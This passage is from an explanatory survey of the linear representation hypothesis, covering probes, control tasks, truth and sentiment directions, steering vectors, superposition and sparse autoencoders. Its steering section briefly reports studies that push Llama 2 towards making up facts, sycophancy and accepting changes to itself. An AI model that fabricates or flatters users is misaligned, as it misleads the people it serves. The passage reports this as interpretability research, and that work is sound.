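| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe improved accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech but by 21.6 points on random labels. The linear probe also memorised many of the random labels. Accounting for the control can change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4).

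*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to the random-label control task. In the real task, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one fixed random label, so the ideal model for the control task only has to memorise. The fact that a probe can memorise random labels does not show that it relied on memory in the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

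Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning succeed when researchers copy them into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

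### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places from around the world through Llama 2 and used linear regression to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the last token of its name. In the 70-billion-parameter version, this probe explained 91% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out places. Similar probes explained 84% of the variance in the years historical figures died, but only 36% in the coordinates of locations within New York City.

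A study that tries only linear probes cannot show that a linear description is best. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained nonlinear probes, with a hidden layer of 256 units. Compared with the linear probes, the share of variance explained rose from 0.911 to 0.926 for the world and fell from 0.359 to 0.312 for New York. This is good evidence that a linear probe captures most of what is readable, but it is not conclusive. A nonlinear probe could in principle copy any linear one exactly, so the lower score for New York must come from overfitting or poor training, and a better nonlinear probe might find more. Poor results from a linear probe are also inconclusive, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong feature, as happened at first with a network trained on the board game Othello.

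The map could also come from the probe instead of the model. If the activations encoded only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country, the regression could learn each country's latitude and longitude from the labels and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random predictions score 0.5. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to get a missing country's relative position right but not its coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location itself, and they acknowledge that features for other regions could explain it.

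*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test with word vectors, including word2vec and GloVe. The averaged vectors of the words in each name explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates, compared with 88–91% for Llama 2. Most of the transformers' advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within those groups, all the representations ordered items poorly.

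A name can also refer to several places, and averaged word vectors do not distinguish them. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors trained on Wikipedia, with one vector per article. These matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller transformer, on coordinates and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on years of death. The transformers also had an advantage, because their vectors give a probe thousands of entries to use, while the Wikipedia vectors have only 300.

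Word vectors encode location because the names of nearby places occur with the same words, such as the names of languages and institutions. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from these co-occurrence patterns and derives that a linear probe should be able to recover years and coordinates. It also predicts how the probe's error depends on the number of dimensions, and the prediction fits vectors trained on Wikipedia. The success of the probes on Llama 2 supports the claim that years and coordinates can be read linearly from the model's activations. But much of that readability may come from the same co-occurrence patterns that produce the offsets in word2vec, so the probes' success is poor evidence that the transformer has built a map.

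The same caution applies to less tangible properties, such as emotion. In Barenholtz's tests, averaged word vectors could distinguish twelve emotions in stories written by a language model that was told not to name the emotion. Keeping the obvious words out of the test texts did not rule out an explanation based on word associations.

### Sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used sentences such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" to look for a sentiment direction. They used five methods, including logistic regression, the difference between the average positive and negative activations, and a search for the direction with the largest effect on the model's output. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while no direction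 had a cosine above 0.03 with a random one. The directions also worked on ordinary web text, where GPT-4's labels matched the predicted sentiment for between 78% and 89% of the tokens at the directions' extremes.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by swapping only the component along one direction between the activations for positive and negative film reviews. In Pythia-1.4B, the direction trained for its effect on the output reversed the model's judgement in 53.5% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the logistic regression direction, 17.4% for the difference between averages, and 0.6% for a random direction. A direction that works well as a probe may therefore be only loosely related to the one that most affects behaviour.

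The model relies on linear information about sentiment. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on reviews, and nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas, where the model had collected the sentiment of the preceding words. But in the swapping experiment, even the best direction left almost half of the judgements unchanged. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction may not fully capture sentiment. It compares positive and negative descriptions of the same event to test whether the difference between them depends on how the sentiment is used.

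### True and false statements

A probe for truth is harder to interpret, because true statements differ from false ones in other ways. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and a likely sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) therefore included negated statements, for which the likely ending is usually false, and tested whether probes transferred between topics. In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some of the negated statements, so the truth probes must have used something else.

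Transfer was weaker in smaller models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the direction from false to true statements for "larger than" was opposite to the one for "smaller than", but in the 70-billion-parameter version the two directions were the same. Probes trained on both kinds of statement also did better on other topics, presumably because they could no longer rely on features that accompany truth in only one kind.

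Logistic regression has a further weakness if one wants the direction of a feature and not just a good classifier. Suppose that four statements have these activations:

- false, not about Europe (0, 0)
- true, not about Europe (1, 0)
- false, about Europe (3, 3)
- true, about Europe (4, 3)

Truth adds (1, 0), which is also the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. But the first entry alone does not separate true from false, because it is 3 for a false statement about Europe and 1 for a true statement about somewhere else. A classifier has to subtract the second entry from the first, which gives 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Its weights are (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from (1, 0).

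Marks and Tegmark found a difference of this kind in the 13-billion-parameter model. They added the direction found by each method to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. A score of 1 meant that the model called them true as confidently as it did true statements. When both methods learned from statements about cities, the difference between averages scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13, although their probes were similarly accurate. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

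These effects do not prove that the direction represents truth. In the smaller model, the direction between the averages for likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, almost as much as the direction learned from true and false statements. The test used Spanish vocabulary, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95. Marks and Tegmark also note that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using their simple statements.

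### Truth over a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemma 3 27B, in longer contexts. They trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" After a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and a few exchanges followed that rule, the probe's results reversed. The probe had apparently learned to detect the expected answer, which is normally the factual one.

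Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so the probe had to work in both situations. They replayed conversations in which a model claims to be conscious or describes itself as a god. The probe still classified answers to general science questions correctly, but for questions about the topic of the conversation, it scored non-factual answers higher than factual ones. The effect was much weaker when the context was a story clearly labelled as science fiction.

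The whole direction cannot simply have reversed its meaning, because the general questions stayed on the correct side. It may instead track which answers suit the role the model is playing, and in most other contexts those answers are also factually correct. Lampinen and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation. A truth probe that passes tests on isolated statements may therefore fail in a long conversation, where a reliable one would be most useful.

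Truth directions may form because they help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of later text. If larger models learn truth directions for the same reason, a conversation full of false claims could well change what the direction indicates about the next claim.

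### Hierarchical concepts

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (April 2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues tested both whether concepts could be read from a model's activations and whether the model used them. They studied chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia in five domains. For each level, they derived a linear map from a concept's activation to its parent's activation, as Hernandez and colleagues had done for other relations. Inverting the map gave a vector for each parent, such as "part of Japan". To make the test harder, they trained the maps on some branches of a hierarchy, for example Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa.

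They then measured how often the best-matching vector identified the correct parent. To test use, they subtracted the vector for the correct parent from the activation and added the one for another parent. An edit succeeded if the model then considered the new parent more likely. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, on facts the model already knew:

| Domain | Correct parent identified | Successful edits |
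|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |

An ordinary linear classifier did worse on both measures in nearly every case, even though its training data included some of the test examples. How linear a concept appears therefore depends partly on which linear method is used.

Maps that Sakata and colleagues trained in one domain often still identified the right parents in another. But edits succeeded far less often, and for some pairs of domains almost none worked. The larger Qwen3 14B showed a similar gap even within a domain. The vectors identified the correct parent for 80% of organisms, but only 12% of the edits succeeded. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information this model uses for its predictions may not be linear. The failed edits are also consistent with the information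 lying along different linear directions from the ones they found.

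## What happens when a concept direction is added to a model's activations

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. It directly tests whether the rest of the network responds to a direction that a linear probe has found. The probe's accuracy does not measure this, because the probe only reads activations.

### How researchers make a steering vector

The usual method starts with pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as a positive and a negative film review. Researchers run both texts of each pair through the model, record the activations at one layer, and average the differences:

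v = (1/n) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)],

where n is the number of pairs, and xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ are the two texts of pair i. The result equals the average positive activation minus the average negative one, so researchers call it the difference of means. They then give the model a new text, replace the activation h at the same layer with h + αv, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way.

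Suppose two positive reviews have activations (3, 1) and (5, 2), and their negative partners have (1, 2) and (2, 0). The differences are (2, −1) and (3, 2), and their mean is v = (2.5, 0.5). With α = 2, adding αv to a new activation of (1, 1) gives (6, 2).

With a single pair and α = 1, this is the same arithmetic used for word analogies in 2013, which added the offset between two vectors to a third. But each vector now represents all the text up to some position instead of a word, and the sum goes into the middle of a network, which continues computing with it. The exclusion rule that inflated analogy scores doesn't apply, because there is no search for the nearest permitted word. However, researchers can try many values of α and many layers and keep the best, which makes success easier to obtain.

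### From one pair to hundreds

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced a version called activation addition, citing word2vec analogies and the smile vector as precedents. It needs only one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The method subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the activations at the first positions of the user's prompt. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote a declaration of love. Turner and colleagues chose each such example from three attempts, after trying various pairs of prompts, so the examples do not show how often the method works.

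In one experiment, researchers steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings by subtracting the activation for a space from the activation for "weddings" and adding the result to the model's activations. At the best layer, more than 90% of the model's continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering.

Steering worked best at the sixth of 48 layers, but adding the vector at the first layer also had an effect. Before the first layer, an activation is still a token's starting vector, so the steering vector there is a difference between two word vectors. Adding it may have much the same effect as adding the word "weddings" to the prompt. The topic experiment is therefore weaker evidence for an abstract direction than its success rate suggests.

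In the sentiment task, the model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The table gives the share of continuations that a separate classifier judged to have the intended sentiment.

| Model | Negative to positive, unsteered | Steered | Positive to negative, unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 17.5% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7% | 66.9% | 13.8% | 26.8% |

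The text also became less fluent. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, an older model from Meta, from positive to negative, a measure of disfluency rose from 9 to 24. But the wedding vector hardly affected GPT-2-XL's answers to factual questions.

Two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one, so a vector from a single pair is noisy, just as the offset between a single pair of words is. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final letter, "A" or "B". One letter marks the answer that matches a behaviour and the other marks the opposite answer, and these roles vary between pairs. The researchers recorded the activation at that letter and, when steering, added the averaged vector at every position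 after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours on 50 new questions each. The table gives the average probability of the matching answer for four of the behaviours in Llama 2 13B Chat, with α at 1 or −1. The system prompt is an instruction to show the behaviour, placed before the conversation.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Vector subtracted | Vector added | System prompt only | System prompt and vector |
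|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring a smaller, earlier reward | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Agreeing with the user to please them | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Adding any of the first three vectors raised the score by 0.17 to 0.26, while subtracting it lowered the score by only 0.05 to 0.12. The fourth, for sycophancy, lowered the score slightly even when Panickssery and colleagues added it. But in free conversation with the 7-billion-parameter version, adding a sycophancy vector produced a reply that endorsed a user's plan to eat only dessert, while subtracting it produced one that objected. Researchers have also linked a direction to a model's tendency to refuse requests.

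Steering had the strongest effect at layer 13 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. Activations for the two kinds of answer began to form separate groups about a third of the way through the network, which may explain why earlier layers were less useful. Moderate steering had little effect on performance on a broad test of knowledge, but stronger steering made the text worse.

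### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector meant to raise a score can do so on average and still lower it on many questions. If it raises the score by 2 on 60 questions and lowers it by 1 on another 40, the average gain is 0.8.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering vectors often have the opposite of their intended effect on individual questions. They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues to make vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that matched the intended behaviour and subtracted its score for the opposite answer. They measured this difference with the vector added at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's "steerability",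 and a negative slope means that the effect is reversed. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

One cause of the variation between questions was the format of the answers. Tan and colleagues randomised whether "A" or "B" was the matching answer, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. Even so, the model was easier to steer towards "A" in some datasets and towards "B" in others, and it showed similar biases between "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

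Tan and colleagues tested whether the vectors still worked in other contexts by adding prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but the effects were weaker on average. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a practical problem because people often want to steer a model towards something it would not normally do.

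Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. How easily a behaviour can be steered therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions that represent it, than on the model.

### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

Joschka Braun looked for an explanation in the activations. His master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, completed in June 2025 and released in February 2026, uses 36 such datasets and the same Llama model. He made each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

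Two geometric measures predicted which datasets would work. One is the average cosine between v and the difference within each pair, which is high if the pairs agree on a direction. The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along v:

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within each group).

If the averages lie at −1 and 1, a spread of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and hardly any overlap between the groups, while a spread of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and heavy overlap. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger effects and fewer reversals. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same two patterns.

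The thesis also compares the length of v with the lengths of the differences averaged to produce it. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their average is short. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as v, while in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences within a dataset were equally long, their average cosine with v would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

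In word2vec, the offsets for inflections typically had a cosine of about 0.56 with their average, so the activation differences for the most steerable behaviours are about as consistent as the offsets between singular and plural nouns were in 2013. In both cases, the average is useful even though the individual differences are far from parallel.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the answer letters. The matching letter is random, so about half the differences include a change from "A" to "B" and the other half a change from "B" to "A". These changes cancel out in the average but lower its cosine with each pair's difference.

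Braun also made vectors from six other kinds of prompt, each of which added an instruction, example answers or both to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Without the answer letters, these pairs agreed so closely that for most datasets, a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the one from the full set. But the vectors did not steer the model any better. Steering therefore tends to work better on datasets whose pairs agree more closely, but changing the prompts to increase agreement does not improve it. One likely reason is that repeating an instruction adds the same difference to every pair, even if that difference has little to do with the behaviour.

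Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour, and he suggests that such representations are often nonlinear. Tan and colleagues mention another possibility, that some datasets combine several behaviours that the model represents separately. Each behaviour could then have its own direction, and only the average of those directions would work badly. The differences would be scattered in either case, so the geometric measures cannot show which explanation is right.

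Even in a dataset that was hard to steer, Braun found that logistic regression gave a direction that separated the positive and negative activations almost without overlap. This result doesn't support the second explanation, because the separation is not evidence of a linear feature. Braun trained the classifier on the same 1,000 activations that he then plotted, and with 4,096 entries per activation, it could have fitted random labels too.

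### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

A simpler way to change a model's behaviour is to ask it to behave differently. Panickssery and colleagues found that asking worked better than the vector for changing the model's preference for earlier rewards, but worse for changing its tendency to make up facts. They also fine-tuned the smaller Llama model (trained its weights further) on the same multiple-choice questions. For three of the seven behaviours, adding or subtracting the vector after fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour more than fine-tuning alone. The vector's effect on sycophancy carried over from multiple-choice answers to free text, but the effect of fine-tuning did not.

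Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made a much larger comparison and got less favourable results for steering. They tested 500 concepts per layer, at two layers in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2. For every concept, they had 72 example texts that included it and 72 that did not. The steered model then responded to ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent.

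The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give

3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2,

while a zero on any question makes the whole score zero. A vector that makes the model talk about nothing but the Golden Gate Bridge therefore gets no credit if the answer ignores the instruction.

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, while the difference of means and most other ways of editing activations did worse. But methods such as the difference of means worked best for recognising whether a text contained a concept. A direction that is good for recognising a concept may therefore not be good for controlling it, as Tigges and colleagues had found for sentiment. Wu and colleagues also found that features from sparse autoencoders scored low, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that such features perform nearly as well as fine-tuning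 when selected and labelled with supervision.

The examples may have put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote those without it, so the vector also contains the difference between the two models' writing.

Wu and colleagues designed a method that, like the difference of means, adds a multiple of one vector. It learns that vector by training it both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example texts. The method was competitive with prompting and fine-tuning, so at least part of the gap comes from how researchers estimate the vector. This suggests that using a single direction is not the main problem.

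Turner and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for OPT, where steering turned 43% of positive reviews negative and prompting turned 31%. But OPT, unlike the Gemma models, wasn't trained to follow instructions, which put prompting at a disadvantage. None of these comparisons directly tests the linear representation hypothesis. An instruction passes through every layer and can affect many features in ways that suit the context, so it could work better than a steering vector even if every concept had its own direction.

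### Other ways to estimate the direction

A difference of means gives long differences more weight than short ones. Suppose three pairs give the differences (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (0, 10). Their average is (0.67, 3.33), which points mostly along the second entry because of the third pair. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, scale every difference to length 1 before adding them. The sum is then about (1.99, 1), which is much closer to the direction of the first two differences.

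Nguyen and Leng derive this rule from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions. If the scaled differences are scattered around one true direction in this way, their sum points in the most likely direction. They also give a version that measures length with the causal inner product of Park and colleagues. Unlike the original theory, Nguyen and Leng's does not need pairs of single words such as "king" and "queen". This matters for a concept like truthfulness, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue.

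Nguyen and Leng report that their vectors are better than earlier ones at detecting and changing concepts in Llama models. But within each of Braun's datasets, the differences varied little in length, so scaling them would hardly change the average. The statistical model also assumes one true direction, so if half the differences pointed one way and half another, the method would still return a single direction between the two.

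### Steering along a curve

As α grows, h + αv moves away from h in a straight line. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (1, 0), then α = 10 gives (13, 4), which has length 13.6 and a cosine of 0.96 with v. The original content now makes up little of the activation. High strengths may produce poor text because the later layers receive activations unlike any that occurred in training, an explanation Braun discusses.

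*Angular Steering* (2025) describes rotating activations instead of adding a vector to them. Turning (3, 4) clockwise by 53 degrees gives (5, 0), which points along v but still has length 5. In a space with thousands of dimensions, one can rotate within a single plane and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Increasing the angle moves the activation around a circle, so its length stays the same. The same rotation can also shift different activations in different directions. For example, it shifts (3, 4) by (2, −4), but it turns (0, 5) to (4, 3), a shift of (4, −2).

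Keeping the length constant prevents one kind of unfamiliar activation, but the rotated vector may still be a combination that no real text produces. Rotation also does not require the concept itself to be curved, because the target can be an ordinary direction even though the path to it is an arc.

Other methods replace h with Wh + b, the same kind of linear map that Hernandez and colleagues tested for relations. Braun's thesis describes a version by Singh and colleagues (2024) that chooses W and b so that one group's activations end up with the same average and spread as the other group's. According to Nguyen and Leng, Singh and colleagues also proved that simple addition is the best choice under certain constraints.

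### What the model's response can establish

Turner and colleagues argue that successful steering is stronger evidence for linear features than a successful probe, because steering shows that the model uses the information. They limit this causal claim to the contexts they examined. The argument is sound within those contexts, because adding v can make the text more positive only if the later layers respond to v.

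A response to v does not require the model to represent the concept linearly, however. Let F(h) be some score that the later layers compute from h, such as the log-odds of a positive word. If F is smooth and α is small, then

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α ∇F(h) · v,

where ∇F(h) lists how sensitive the score is to each entry of h. Almost any vector will therefore change the score in proportion to α, at least for a small push. Tan and colleagues make the same point when they distinguish local from global linearity. The hypothesis predicts that one direction will work across very different inputs, so their tests with changed prompts are more demanding than tests on familiar ones. The vectors that transferred well support the hypothesis for those behaviours. Failures are harder to interpret, because a concept may have a direction that the researchers estimated badly.

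The model may also respond to a direction it does not normally use. Suppose the later layers compute sentiment by adding the first two entries of an activation, but only the first entry varies in ordinary text. Adding (0, 1) then changes the result as much as adding (1, 0), although the model never stores sentiment in the second entry. A difference of means would not return (0, 1), because it contains only differences that occur in real activations, but optimising a vector to change the output could. However, a difference of means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts, and perhaps only a small part of it causes the effect.

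To test whether a model needs a direction, researchers remove it instead of adding it. For sentiment, the two kinds of evidence agree. Tigges and colleagues found that removing their sentiment direction eliminated most of the model's above-chance accuracy on film reviews. For most of the behaviours in the steering studies, researchers have published only the effects of adding and subtracting a vector.

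Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. The vectors that Braun made from his seven kinds of prompt had cosines with one another between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they performed similarly on average. Even vectors with a low cosine can have a component in common. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.26 with a third and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.07. The seven vectors could therefore share one effective direction, combined in each with components that have no effect. If that fully explained their similar performance, they should succeed and fail on the same questions. They did tend to work on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types, but agreement on individual questions was much lower, and negative for some pairs.

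## Superposition and the search for more features than dimensions

Steering requires only that a network respond to one direction, but the sum meaning of the linear representation hypothesis requires a direction for every feature. An activation with 4,096 entries allows at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more people, places, topics and grammatical patterns than that. If each has its own direction, some of the directions must overlap.

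This arrangement, called superposition, is plausible for two reasons. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Most features are also absent from most inputs, so two overlapping directions are seldom in use at once. Mathematicians studying compressed sensing had already proved that one can often recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of weighted sums if nearly all the numbers are zero.

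### A toy model with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. Each input x to their toy model is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to restore them:

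h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every one of these directions, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance I of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Without the ReLU, the network gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and ignores the others, whatever the sparsity. With the ReLU, sparsity matters. These are the results for five features of unequal importance in two dimensions:

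- When every feature is always present, the two most important ones get directions at right angles, and the network drops the other three.
- At 80% sparsity, the network stores the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

Suppose the pentagon is regular, its five directions have length 1, and every entry of b is −0.309. Neighbouring directions then have a dot product of 0.309, and the other pairs have a dot product of −0.809. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the five dot products are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Adding b and applying the ReLU gives 0.691 for feature 1 and zero for the others, so the feature is right but its value is too low. If features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, however, the output is 0.309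 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for everything else, including the two features that are present.

At 80% sparsity, two or more of the five features occur together in 26% of inputs. At 90%, this happens in only 8%, so such mistakes matter less and the fifth feature becomes worth storing.

Elhage and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula for the network without a ReLU, whose loss behaves like

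Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²,

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference between them. In this network, an extra feature never repays the interference it causes. The ReLU makes negative interference free when only one feature is present, because it turns the unwanted negative outputs into zeros. This is why pairs of opposite directions appear first as sparsity rises. The transitions are abrupt: a small change in sparsity or importance can move a feature from being left out to sharing a dimension.

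Elhage and colleagues saw much the same pattern with 80 features in 20 dimensions, but they say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) aims to give rigorous guarantees for the same model. A more basic limitation is that the step h = Wx is linear by design, so the experiment cannot test whether networks represent features linearly. It does answer the objection that networks would run out of dimensions if they represented features this way.

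### Several senses in one word vector

Word vectors had supplied an earlier example. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to a word such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. They argued that its vector is a weighted sum,

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + …,

where tie₁ and tie₂ are the separate words we would have if each sense had its own spelling. Their reasoning extends the random-walk model they had used to explain analogies. Under the extended model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. If 70% of the uses of "tie" concern clothing, then 70% of the surroundings in that average do too, and the weights should be 0.7 and 0.3.

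To test this, they merged random pairs of words by replacing both words throughout Wikipedia with one made-up word, then trained a vector for each made-up word. When they merged 1,000 pairs, the new GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted sums. When they merged 30,000 pairs, about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still 0.77.

Finding the senses of a real word is harder because a vector can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding, which searches for a shared set of directions so that each word vector is approximately a sum of just a few of them. For vectors with 300 entries, they got the best results with about 2,000 directions and at most five per word. The five for "tie" lie near the words "trousers", "season", "scoreline", "wires" and "operatic". The "operatic" direction looks like a mistake, and Arora and colleagues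 say that the last one or two directions for a word often are.

They also had the method pick the true senses of 200 ambiguous words out of lists of 20 candidates. When it chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses, about as well as non-native English speakers did.

These word vectors have more meaningful directions than dimensions, though nobody designed them that way. But a word's senses add up in its vector because that one vector has to serve for every use of the word. A transformer's activation only has to represent the sense in use, so this argument gives no reason to expect similar sums in later layers.

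### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that does for activations what sparse coding did for word vectors. Given an activation h, it computes an amount for each feature in a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activation from those amounts:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b and c are lists of constants, and each d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. The toy model compresses known features, whereas the autoencoder estimates unknown features from compressed activations.

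A good reconstruction by itself is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a large enough dictionary can approximate almost any collection of vectors. Stronger evidence requires showing that the features are interpretable and that the model uses them.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they focused on one with 4,096. They chose a weak method because a more powerful algorithm might find features in the activations that the transformer could not use.

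The researchers judged most features by looking at the texts that activated them. For a few, such as features for Arabic script and DNA sequences, they could also write a program that estimates whether a text belongs to the category. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The feature misses some Arabic tokens, including a common prefix that has a feature of its own.

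Removing this feature from the activations made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic text. That is useful evidence because the autoencoder was trained without information about the transformer's output. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages, so someone studying single neurons would have missed the feature. A second transformer, which differed only in its random starting weights, had a feature whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with the first feature's.

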